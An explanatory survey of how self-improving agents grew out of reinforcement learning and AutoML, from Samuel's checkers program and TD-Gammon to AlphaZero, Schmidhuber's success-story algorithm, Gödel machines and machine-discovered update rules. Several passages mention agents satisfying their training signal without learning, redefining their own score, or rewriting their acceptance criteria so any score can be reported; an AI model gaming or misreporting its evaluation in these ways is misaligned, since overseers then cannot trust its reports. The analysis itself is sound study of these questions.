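# Origins of self-improving agents in reinforcement learning and automated machine learning (AutoML)

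## What self-improvement means and which two fields it came from

A self-improving agent is an AI system that uses the results of its own work to change itself so that it does better on later tasks. Most such agents today combine a large language model (a neural network that produces text, including program code) with ordinary software, including written instructions, stored notes and tools the model can call. The system may revise any of these. The research is young and growing fast. Of the 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 74% date from 2026. They complain that the field's labels, such as self-refine, self-reward and self-evolve, cover very different things, from a model that corrects a slip in its draft to an agent that rewrites its own code.

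Many of the ideas behind self-improving agents are older than language models. They come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward, and automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program searches for a good way to set up a learning system.

### Reinforcement learning

A dog can learn to sit on command without being told what the word means. It tries things, some of them earn a biscuit, and after enough repetitions it mostly does what earns biscuits. Reinforcement learning trains programs the same way. The computing society ACM, which gave its 2024 Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for founding the field, describes agents as entities that perceive and act, and reward as a signal about the quality of an agent's behavior (ACM, 2025).

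In the usual mathematical setting, called a Markov decision process, the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then lands in a new state, partly by chance, and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the total reward over time, which researchers write as an expected sum:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

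Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy (the weights, if the policy is a neural network), and γ, which is at most 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The older theory of such processes assumed that the agent already knew how its environment behaves and what rewards it gives. Barto and Sutton dropped that assumption in the early 1980s, so their agent has to learn these things by acting. The method needs so little information in advance that it applies to a huge range of problems. ACM gives as examples AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and the second phase of ChatGPT's training, which uses human feedback.

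### AutoML

Before training a model, people have to decide such things as how to clean the data, which learning algorithm to use, and how to set its hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes at each step. People used to make these choices by experience and trial and error, but in AutoML a search program makes them.

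In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues applied the same kind of search to a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. They used Vizier, Google's tool for tuning machine learning systems, and told it which values each ingredient could take, such as zero to half a teaspoon of salt, 150 to 500 grams of sugar, and dark, milk or white chocolate chips. Vizier then ran Bayesian optimization, which fitted a statistical model to the ratings so far, used it to predict the rating of any recipe, and proposed the recipes with the largest expected improvement. Cooks baked these recipes, Google employees rated the cookies, and the new ratings went back into the model.

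After 144 such experiments, the cookies were good but differed between the two cities where the team worked. The Pittsburgh recipes tasted clearly of cayenne pepper, while the best California recipe had much less sugar and little or no cayenne. Tasters in Pittsburgh compared each cookie with a control cookie in an organized tasting, while those in California picked one up with lunch and filled in a form at the door. The team also halved the upper limit for cayenne in California. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from local taste and how much from how the team set up the search, a difficulty that recurs with agents.

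### Inner loop, outer loop and the parts of a search

Hyperparameter tuning involves two processes, one that does the work and another that changes how the work gets done. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan et al., 2022) surveys research that combines reinforcement learning with AutoML, and its notation separates these processes into an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a reinforcement learning agent adjusts its parameters θ to raise its expected return J(θ; ζ). The symbol ζ covers whatever the designer left open, from a single hyperparameter to the choice of a whole algorithm, and it stays fixed while the inner loop runs. The outer loop picks a value of ζ, lets the inner loop train an agent with it, and uses the result to pick the next value. One step of the outer loop can therefore require an entire training run. When an outer loop learns a learning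 procedure from experience with many tasks, researchers call this meta-learning.

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) splits the outer loop further, sorting methods for automatically designing neural networks by three features. The search space is the set of candidates the search could in principle find. The search strategy uses the results so far to pick the next candidate, and has to balance trying new regions against refining what already works. The evaluation method estimates how good a candidate is. The simplest evaluation method trains each network in full and tests it on held-out data, but this takes so much computation that much research goes into estimates that need less.

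*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) later divided the search for better agents in the same way. The table compares the three cases.

| Part of the search | Cookies (Kochanski and colleagues) | Neural networks (Elsken and colleagues) | Agents (Hu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search space | Ranges for each ingredient | Networks built from allowed layers and connections | Agents written as program code |
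| Search method | Bayesian optimization | Random search, evolution, reinforcement learning and others | A language model that writes new agents after reading earlier ones |
| Evaluation method | Ratings by tasters | Accuracy after training, or a cheaper estimate | Score on a set of validation tasks |

According to a later survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the split does not fit "one-shot" methods, which train a single large network containing all the candidates. These methods do the search and the evaluation together, so nobody can swap one while keeping the other.

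### The agent as a model plus a scaffold

Reinforcement learning used the word "agent" for anything that perceives and acts. In work since about 2022 it usually means something more specific. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write it as

A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g).

θ still stands for the weights, now those of the language model. Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g. The control logic is the code that routes and schedules the model's calls and enforces limits on them. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a harness. Chen and colleagues call a model an agent only when it runs in a loop, observing and acting repeatedly until some condition stops it, so a model that answers one query is not yet an agent.

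Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude an agent's temporary state, X, from the definition. X builds up as the agent works and includes the conversation so far and half-finished plans. It can affect the agent's behavior a great deal, but the system normally discards it when the task ends.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can already change θ, since the model's weights act as the policy. Changing Σ takes the agent outside the classical theory, which assumes a fixed set of actions, because a new tool gives the agent new actions. Unlike weights, prompts and code are discrete text. Developers mostly improve them by proposing and testing variants, which is much closer to what AutoML does with recipes and settings.

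### Four things that go by the name of improvement

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches (small changes to a program) without testing them first to distinguish most of the cases.

Suppose a reminder to run the tests is added only to the current job. It improves the patch without changing the agent. This is *a better answer within one task*, because only X has changed.

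*Learning under a fixed rule* is broader and older. Pu and colleagues start from computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, which says that a program learns if its measured performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. The definition doesn't specify where the experience comes from. A spam filter that engineers train on mail sorted by other people learns in this sense, but nobody would say it improved itself.

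*Self-improvement* is a lasting change to an agent, produced by its own activity, that raises its later performance. The coding agent improves itself when it notices its habit, writes "run the tests" into its standing instructions, checks the new version on held-out tasks (tasks not used in making the change) and keeps that version.

A system that learns by a fixed rule can also be self-improving. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned from playing itself, by a rule that never changed. Ren and colleagues therefore call it a learning system rather than a self-improving one. But their formal definition includes a language model whose weights are updated by a fixed algorithm using the model's own runs. It seems cleaner to count both systems as self-improving and to consider whether the rule changes only under the last notion.

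*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. In Pu and colleagues' coding example, the agent first revises the rule that selects its training examples, which changes how later versions learn. It then revises the procedure that revises such rules. The old procedure adjusted the rule directly from counts of failures, and the new one searches over several candidate rules and stays in use for later rounds. Pu and colleagues count only this last change as recursive.

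Others draw the boundary differently. In Chen and colleagues' version, open-ended recursive self-improvement has no fixed outside standard, because the system may also change the criteria by which it judges improvement. Pu and colleagues hold the acceptance criteria fixed in their recursive case. Their usage is easier to work with, because a system that rewrites its own criteria can report any score, and an outsider then can't tell whether it improved.

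### Hard cases

A chatbot that revises one answer and then forgets the revision is not self-improving, because the next user meets the same chatbot. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that saving the corrected answer is not enough unless some reusable part of the system also changes. If the chatbot writes a general lesson into a memory that it reads at the start of every later conversation, and later answers improve, then Σ has changed and the chatbot counts as self-improving. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat the robot system Zeva as a boundary case. Its memory carries over between retries within an episode but not into later episodes.

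Bayesian optimization significantly improved AlphaGo, as Parker-Holder and colleagues recount. A separate program found the better settings, so AlphaGo did not improve its own settings. Taken together, the two programs can be said to have improved through their own trials, but the pair was not recursive because the optimizer kept searching by the same rule. A fixed rule can still produce better learners for years. Pu and colleagues classify AutoML in general the same way, because the search revises the learning setup without human help while the search rule stays fixed.

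A tuner such as Bayesian optimization has settings of its own, including how strongly it favors untried regions. It can be run once to tune those settings, and the best ones it finds can be kept. The change lasts, the tuner produced it, and the tuner may now be better at tuning, which raises the question of whether a single run like this counts as recursion.

Luo and colleagues give the most exact test. Let I₀ be the improver before it gained some knowledge and I₁ the improver after. Give both the same new failures F. Each devises a learning procedure in response, and J is the score of a learner trained by that procedure, with the same starting point and the same budget in every case. Recursion needs two results:

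R1: J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

R2: J(S₁(F)) > the larger of J(I₁(F)) and J(S₀(F))

S₁ is the successor that I₁ produces when it revises itself using its new knowledge, and S₀ is the successor it produces when the experimenter withholds that knowledge. R1 requires a better improver, and R2 requires that this gain contribute to the next one. R2 therefore rules out a revision that does nothing and a revision that would have worked just as well without the earlier round.

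A single self-tuning run can meet R1 if the tuned tuner beats the old one on fresh problems, but it cannot meet R2 because there has been no second round. At most, it produces a better tuner and a mechanism that might recurse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a real system similar to this case, AIDE², which searches over the harness code of agents that do AI research and scores each candidate by how well its research turns out under a fixed budget. A better research agent is also a better optimizer. By the test above, the second step would come when such an agent improves the search that produced it, and does so better than it could have before it was improved.

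Few experiments meet this standard. Luo and colleagues found that none of the robot studies they reviewed had isolated a gain due to recursion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a different survey from the one by Chen and colleagues, covers AI systems generally. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but it finds no proof so far of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

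### Inheritance and resemblance

An agent that rewrites its prompts by trial and score looks much like the cookie experiment, but that doesn't prove anyone took the idea from there. Proposing options, testing them and keeping the best is obvious enough that people can think of it independently.

The strongest evidence that an agent descends from an earlier method is shared code, as when its developers call an existing tuning library to choose prompts. Citation is the next strongest. It shows that researchers used an earlier idea if it appears where they define their own method, but in a list of related work it shows only that they knew of the idea, perhaps only after they had finished. Hu and colleagues provide a clear example of use. They write that they formulate agent design as an optimization process in the manner of AutoML, cite Elsken and colleagues' survey there, and name the same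 three parts. A few lines later, in the same definition, they cite Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook for the balance between exploring and exploiting.

The third kind is people who worked in both fields. Frank Hutter co-wrote both the 2018 survey of network design and the 2022 survey that brought AutoML to reinforcement learning. His work in both fields makes it likely that methods passed between them, but it does not show which ones.

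A shared structure, term or equation shows that two ideas are similar, but not that one came from the other. Ren and colleagues' survey connects the way a language model adapts to examples in its prompt with "fast-weight" networks from 1991, in which one network sets the weights of another. The connection is based on a mathematical equivalence that researchers worked out about thirty years later. It may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the designers of today's models learned anything from the earlier work. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published the 1991 work, also co-wrote the survey, so it is worth looking for separate evidence before concluding that his work influenced today's models. Missing citations are only weak evidence against influence, because researchers often pick up an idea from colleagues or software without knowing who had it first.

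## Reinforcement learning: agents that train on their own play and change how they learn

Most learning programs depend on people for their training signal, in the form of labels, ratings or a hand-designed reward. A program that plays a board game against itself needs much less help, because its opponent is always about as strong as it is and the game's rules determine who won. Researchers have trained programs on their own games since the 1950s, and since the 1980s some have also tried to build agents that change their own learning rule.

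### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described a program that chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead. It scored the positions it could reach, assuming that each side would pick the moves best for itself. The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

Each f measured a feature of the position, such as how freely each side could move, and each c was the weight given to that feature. The program had to find good weights without anyone telling it which positions were good.

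Samuel solved this by comparing the formula's scores at two points in the game. A rough formula misjudges many positions when applied to them directly, but it is more reliable when the program first looks ahead and scores the positions that play will probably lead to. So the program saved the score of each position and, on its next turn, computed a new score with look-ahead. Suppose the saved score was 6 and the new one is 10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +4, so the first score was probably too low. The program should then give more weight to the features that raised the first score and less to those that lowered it.

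The program made these corrections by keeping, for each feature, a running correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta. It gave the feature with the highest correlation the largest allowed weight and reduced the other weights by powers of two. For example, a feature with a third of the top correlation got an eighth of the top weight. A negative correlation reversed the feature's sign.

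The program also changed which features it used. Samuel supplied 38, of which 16 were in the formula at any time and 22 were in a reserve list. After each move, the program gave a mark to the feature with the lowest correlation. When a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top. This happened once every eight moves on average, so a discarded feature returned to the formula after about 176 moves. Samuel wanted the program to invent features itself but found no satisfactory way to do it.

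Early attempts to have one learner play both sides went badly, so Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. Samuel treated three losses as a sign that Alpha was stuck, and the program then set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero.

Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a program could satisfy this kind of training signal without learning to play. A formula that only counted the squares on the board would give the same score every time, so delta would always be zero and the program would have nothing to correct. To prevent this, Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term by hand and kept the program from changing it. That term also defined the task, because with its sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away"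 checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The learning was erratic, with at least 20 different features holding the top weight at some point. Alpha played extremely poorly in the first seven games, but by the last seven games people were describing the program as a better-than-average player. Samuel then made several repairs, including one to how the program assigned credit. It had been rewarding the position just before a spectacular move instead of the quieter moves that had prepared it. In a second series, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six, and the weights were much steadier. The two results are hard to compare, though, because a programming error stopped Beta from receiving new formulas for part of the second series, leaving Alpha with an outdated opponent.

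After its first 28 games, the program still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables". The new program was much stronger but still could not beat checkers masters.

### TD-Gammon

The backgammon program TD-Gammon used a neural network in place of Samuel's list of features. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the network takes in a board position and estimates the chances of each possible result. It learns by temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton had formalized, which moves each prediction toward the one that follows it. After every move the weights w change as follows:

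wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Y is the network's prediction, α is the learning rate, and ∇Y is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that prediction. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and then, one move later, 60%, the update raises its estimate for the earlier position. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction, so the network learns from something outside its own estimates, as Samuel's program did through the piece-advantage term.

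The network chose the moves for both sides from the start, when its weights were random. Within a few thousand games the networks had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed checkers, even though random games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. The best network that saw only the raw board had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The hidden units had also formed patterns that resembled useful features, so the network had partly done what Samuel could not get his program to do.

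People contributed a good deal to the strongest versions of TD-Gammon. The program reached master level only after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to its input. People also supplied its formula for doubling the stakes. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, and version 2.1 lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

Backgammon may also suit self-play unusually well. The dice keep producing new positions, so two weak players learning from each other could not easily settle into a narrow routine. TD-Gammon alone is therefore weak evidence that self-play would work elsewhere.

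### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go, and the Japanese game shogi from self-play alone. David Silver and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero repeatedly trains a single neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability p for each legal move and a value v that predicts the game's result.

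1. *Search.* Before each move the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. In each one it follows the moves that maximize Q + U. Q is the average value that earlier simulations found for a move. U is larger for moves that the network favors and smaller for moves that the search has already tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that value to update Q for every move on the way there.
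2. *Play.* The program counts how often the search tried each move, turns the counts into probabilities π, and picks a move from them. It plays both sides like this until the game ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
3. *Training.* The program adjusts the network to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the value toward the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search.
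4. *Stronger search.* The updated network guides the next simulations, which now start from better guesses and yield better targets for the next round of training.

The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network would pick on its own. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 with the network alone. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four, so a gap of more than 2,000 points meant the network could still learn a lot from search.

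AlphaGo Zero also had a counterpart to Samuel's Beta. A new network took over generating self-play games only if it beat the current best network in at least 55% of 400 games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six. Ren and colleagues point out that self-play supplies a curriculum that gets harder as the player improves.

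### Did these programs improve themselves?

Like Samuel's program, TD-Gammon and AlphaZero count as self-improving because training on their own games made them lastingly better. All three also each learned by a fixed rule. For example, nothing AlphaZero learned could change its loss, the number of simulations or the formula for Q + U.

It is harder to say whether AlphaZero was recursive. Its network helps produce its own training targets, so a better network produces better targets. If researchers trained one new network on games from an early AlphaZero and another on the same number of games from a late one, the second would almost certainly end up stronger. In that limited sense, the system got better at producing improvements. But it had no way to find a better procedure for learning from the data, and Pu and colleagues' stricter notion of recursion requires that kind of change.

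### Schmidhuber's proposals of 1987 and 1994

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber set out to build a system that could change how it learns. He argued that no small set of learning algorithms would be enough, so a system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve problems.

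One proposal in the thesis used genetic programming, which evolves programs by varying them and keeping the better ones. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) recounts applying this method to itself, so that one level of evolution searched for better ways of evolving, the next level searched for better ways of doing that, and so on. A second proposal used a small programming language that could extend and refer to itself. The thesis reported a few experiments with the language but stated that none showed a concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers available were far too weak to make one likely.

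One inspiration was Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber objected that EURISKO relied on its user to interpret its output and weed out unproductive rules. An agent that changed its own learning rule would need a way to judge the changes without a user.

Schmidhuber's 1994 report, *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, proposed reward per unit of time as the measure of success and removed the separate levels. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) defines a self-modifying policy as one that contains modifiable parts of the learning algorithm, so an agent that changes its policy can also change how it makes later changes.

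Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, built an agent that changes how it learns. Its policy is a table of probabilities from which it draws simple instructions, one after another. Most instructions do ordinary work, such as adding two numbers. One, called IncProb, raises a chosen probability in the table by 15%. The agent can use IncProb to make multiplication more likely at some place in the table, or to make IncProb itself more or less likely. At first the instructions are random, so most of these changes are useless or harmful, and the agent needs a way to undo them.

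### The success-story algorithm

The success-story algorithm does this by keeping a stack of checkpoints. Each checkpoint records the time and the total reward so far, and above it the agent saves whatever it needs to undo the changes it makes next. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times of the checkpoints still on the stack, oldest first. At each evaluation the algorithm requires that

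R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

The agent must have earned reward faster since the first checkpoint than over its whole life, faster still since the second, and so on up to the newest. If the newest checkpoint fails this test, the algorithm undoes every change made since that checkpoint, removes the checkpoint and tests the previous one.

For example, an agent has earned 10 points by step 100. It sets a checkpoint and makes change A. At step 200 it has 30 points, sets another checkpoint and makes change B. At step 300 it has 48 points.

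| Evaluation at step | Total reward | Rate since step 200 | Rate since step 100 | Rate over whole life | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | – | – | 0.10 | First checkpoint, then change A |
| 200 | 30 | – | 0.20 | 0.15 | A stays; second checkpoint, then change B |
| 300 | 48 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | B goes, A stays |

Change B fails because the agent earned less reward per step under it than it has since step 100, even though it earned more than its lifetime average. The agent restores the policy it had before B and continues. Change A stays in place for now, but every later evaluation tests it again.

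The rule takes long-term effects into account. If A brought no reward itself but made a later, valuable change possible, the reward from that later change would count in A's favor. Time spent on learning counts too, so a clever but slow learning procedure must bring enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. Unlike many reinforcement learning proofs, the method does not assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment.

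However, the agent lives only once, so the algorithm can't compare how it does with and without a change. Suppose the tasks in the example get harder after step 300 and the agent has only 60 points by step 600. Its rate since step 100 is then 50/500 = 0.10, the same as over its whole life, and the algorithm undoes A even if the agent would have done worse without it. If the tasks got easier instead, the algorithm could keep a useless change. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that if reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, the algorithm can satisfy the rule only by keeping no changes.

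Their cleanest experiment used a simpler learner in a maze with up to seven goals. This learner searched for short programs that led to a goal, then raised the probabilities of the instructions in each successful program. When it carried its experience through the whole sequence of tasks, it needed 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 873,000 with it. The learner kept 63 changes with the algorithm and accumulated 996 without it. In one case, the probabilities favored the solution for the fifth goal so strongly that the learner struggled to find the sixth until the algorithm undid some of the changes. Since the two versions differed only in the undoing (and each used its best learning rate), this is good evidence that undoing helps. But the learning procedure was fixed, so the experiment does not show whether an agent can improve its own learning procedure.

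The self-modifying agent had a different test, which was to compute a series of functions, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸, moving on to the next as its reward improved. It mastered the last one after about 100 million trials, while the team estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷. Much of that gap may be due to the graded series of tasks, which random search did not have. The agent made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived. It used IncProb much more often soon after the start and much less near the end, when little remained to learn. The agent seems to have learned when to learn, though Schmidhuber and colleagues say it was difficult to determine how far it had used self-modification to improve its self-modification.

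In a third experiment, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before one of them could reach a goal. Averaged over four runs, the time per trial fell from 300,000 steps to about 5,000. Several standard methods had failed to solve the task. Schmidhuber (2017) credits the gain to "recursive self-modifications only". Showing that the recursion mattered would require running the same agents with their modification procedure frozen and measuring how much of the gain remained. Luo and colleagues now ask for a similar comparison.

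The method found few users. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, described it as "waiting to be re-discovered".

### The Gödel machine

Evidence from past reward can mislead, as in the example above, and it does not guarantee that a change is the best one available. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel, requires proof instead. In Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, the machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for a proof that switching to new code immediately would bring more expected reward over the rest of the machine's life than keeping the current code. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new code may replace any part of the old, including the proof searcher.

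The proof shows that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code and continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. Each rewrite is therefore optimal, given the machine's axioms, in the sense that waiting would not be better. The success-story algorithm has no comparable guarantee, but it can act on any change that seems to work.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself on realistic tasks, although Ren and colleagues mention a 2012 attempt to work toward an implementation. The proof requirement depends on several premises, each hard to meet.

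*The goal is a formula.* The machine needs axioms that turn events into reward. Schmidhuber's example is an axiom by which total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". Such a formula is easy to write for a game. For an assistant that should write useful software, any formula would only approximate usefulness, and the proof would hold only for that approximation.

*The machine has a correct description of itself.* The axioms must include the machine's initial program and specify how every instruction changes its memory. This is feasible for a simple processor but much harder for a data center full of interacting hardware and software. An error in the description can make a proof worthless.

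*The axioms about the environment are strong enough.* The machine has to derive expected reward, so it needs axioms about how the world responds to its actions. Schmidhuber allows very weak ones, for instance that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. These are probably true, but they imply little about the value of a particular rewrite. Stronger axioms would allow more proofs, but someone would have to know that they are true.

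The proof has to compare everything that might happen after the switch with everything that might happen without it. Ren and colleagues stress that this includes all the later self-modifications either version might make.

The machine can adopt a rewrite only if a proof that the rewrite is useful exists and the machine can find it in time. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so a machine will have to pass over some good rewrites. It will miss others because its time and memory are limited. The time needed to go through all proofs in order of length grows exponentially with proof length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries programs that generate proofs. Its running time grows at the best possible rate, but that guarantee ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

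The premise about the environment seems to be the most serious obstacle. If the machine finds a faster sorting routine, it can perhaps prove that the new routine gives the same output in fewer steps, which requires almost no knowledge of the outside world. By contrast, whether an agent built on a language model would benefit from adding "run the tests" to its instructions depends on how the model responds to those words and on which programs users will bring. No one has axioms for either, and a faster theorem prover would not supply them.

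Schmidhuber responds to the worry about unprovable rewrites by saying that humans cannot do much without a proof either. This seems hasty, because engineers routinely adopt changes that did well in tests and accept that some will turn out badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent named after the Gödel machine, takes the same approach, using benchmark scores instead of proofs.

### Learning rules inside a recurrent network

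Another way to get a new learning rule is to train a network until its ordinary operation amounts to learning. According to Schmidhuber's 2020 account, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues showed in 2001 that a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, could learn to learn quadratic functions of two variables from examples.

In 2016 two teams brought this idea to reinforcement learning. Yan Duan and colleagues called their method *RL²*, and Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind published theirs as *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. In both, a recurrent network receives each new observation together with its last action and the resulting reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network over many related tasks. The network keeps its internal state throughout each task, so it can use what it has just learned, and resets that state before the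 next. After training, the researchers freeze the weights. The network still improves during a new task because its internal state changes with experience, as the weights do in an ordinary learner.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how specialized such a learned rule can be. The agent had five pulls, each on any of eleven levers. One lever gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever was the good one. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant it was lever 2. The trained agent pulled the eleventh lever first and the good one from then on. A standard algorithm for such problems treats each reward only as evidence about the lever that produced it, so it would have rated the eleventh a poor choice.

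The fast learning in these agents changes only their temporary state, so it isn't self-improvement. The lasting change happened during training, under a fixed algorithm that people had chosen.

### Meta-gradients

Meta-gradients adjust the learning rule while the agent is learning. Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver presented the method in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Let η be some setting of the learning rule, for example the discount γ on later rewards. The agent first makes an ordinary update to its weights, which depends on η:

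θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

Here τ is a stretch of experience. It then tests the new weights θ′ on a fresh stretch τ′ with a performance measure J, and asks how J would have changed if η had been slightly different. By the chain rule of calculus,

dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dη)

The first factor measures how the update affected performance, and the second measures how η affected the update. The agent moves η a little in the direction that raises J, then continues learning with the new setting. The outer loop described earlier now takes much less computation, since each outer step needs only a few updates instead of a complete training run. Population-based training, which trains many agents at once and copies settings from the better ones, also changes settings during training but needs no derivatives.

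The measure J needs its own discount, which Xu and colleagues kept fixed. If the agent could also change this discount, it could raise its score by changing how the score is defined. For much the same reason, Samuel had kept his program from changing the piece-advantage term.

On 57 Atari video games, tuning γ and a related setting in this way gave better results than the best earlier methods. However, people still designed the form of the update, and the agent could adjust only the settings they had provided.

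### Update rules discovered by machine

Researchers had worked out the standard update rules by hand over many years. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked whether a machine could discover an entire rule, including a substitute for value functions, the predictions of future reward on which most reinforcement learning relies. Their agent produced a policy and a vector of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the learned update rule, determined how both should change. They trained this network with meta-gradients so that agents using it would earn more reward.

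The rule came to use the unassigned numbers as predictions and to update earlier predictions from later ones, much as temporal-difference learning does. Oh and colleagues had trained it only on toy environments such as small grid worlds, but it also worked on Atari games, though less well than the best human-designed rules. In the same year, Schmidhuber's group presented MetaGenRL, which searched for simple loss functions and also found rules that worked in environments quite different from those used in training.

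A DeepMind team with several of the same members published a much larger version, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), in *Nature*. Each agent produces a policy, two kinds of prediction without fixed meaning (one about the current observation and one about each possible action), and some conventional predictions, including the value of each action. A "meta-network" serves as the learning rule. It reads a stretch of the agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings and computes targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to come closer to those targets. Many agents learn at the same time in different environments, and meta-gradients from all of them improve the meta-network.

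Training on 57 Atari games produced a rule that the team called Disco57. Its average score on those games, taken over the middle half of the results, was 13.86 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. That was higher than the score of any existing rule, including the one used by MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. Disco57 also needed less computation to run than MuZero. The best version emerged after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each.

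The Atari score measures how well the rule performs on the same 57 games used in the search. Results on games left out of the search are stronger evidence that the rule works more generally. On the 16 games of the ProcGen benchmark, which generates new levels at random, Disco57 again beat the published methods. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using 103 environments and did even better on some unfamiliar tasks, reaching human level in the survival game Crafter. More varied experience seems to produce a more general rule.

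The team also looked at what the unassigned predictions had come to represent. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how uncertain the agent's policy would soon become, which standard value functions do not track and which people had not built into the search.

During discovery, this system improves its own learning rule from its own experience, which none of the self-play programs could do. But it does so through an ordinary meta-gradient method that it cannot change, and the rule is frozen once discovery ends. A better Disco rule produces better game-playing agents, but those agents do not help design the next rule. The efficiency figures for Disco57 cover the use of the finished rule. A fair comparison with a hand-designed rule would also count the compute used in the search, either in full or spread over all the later runs that benefit.

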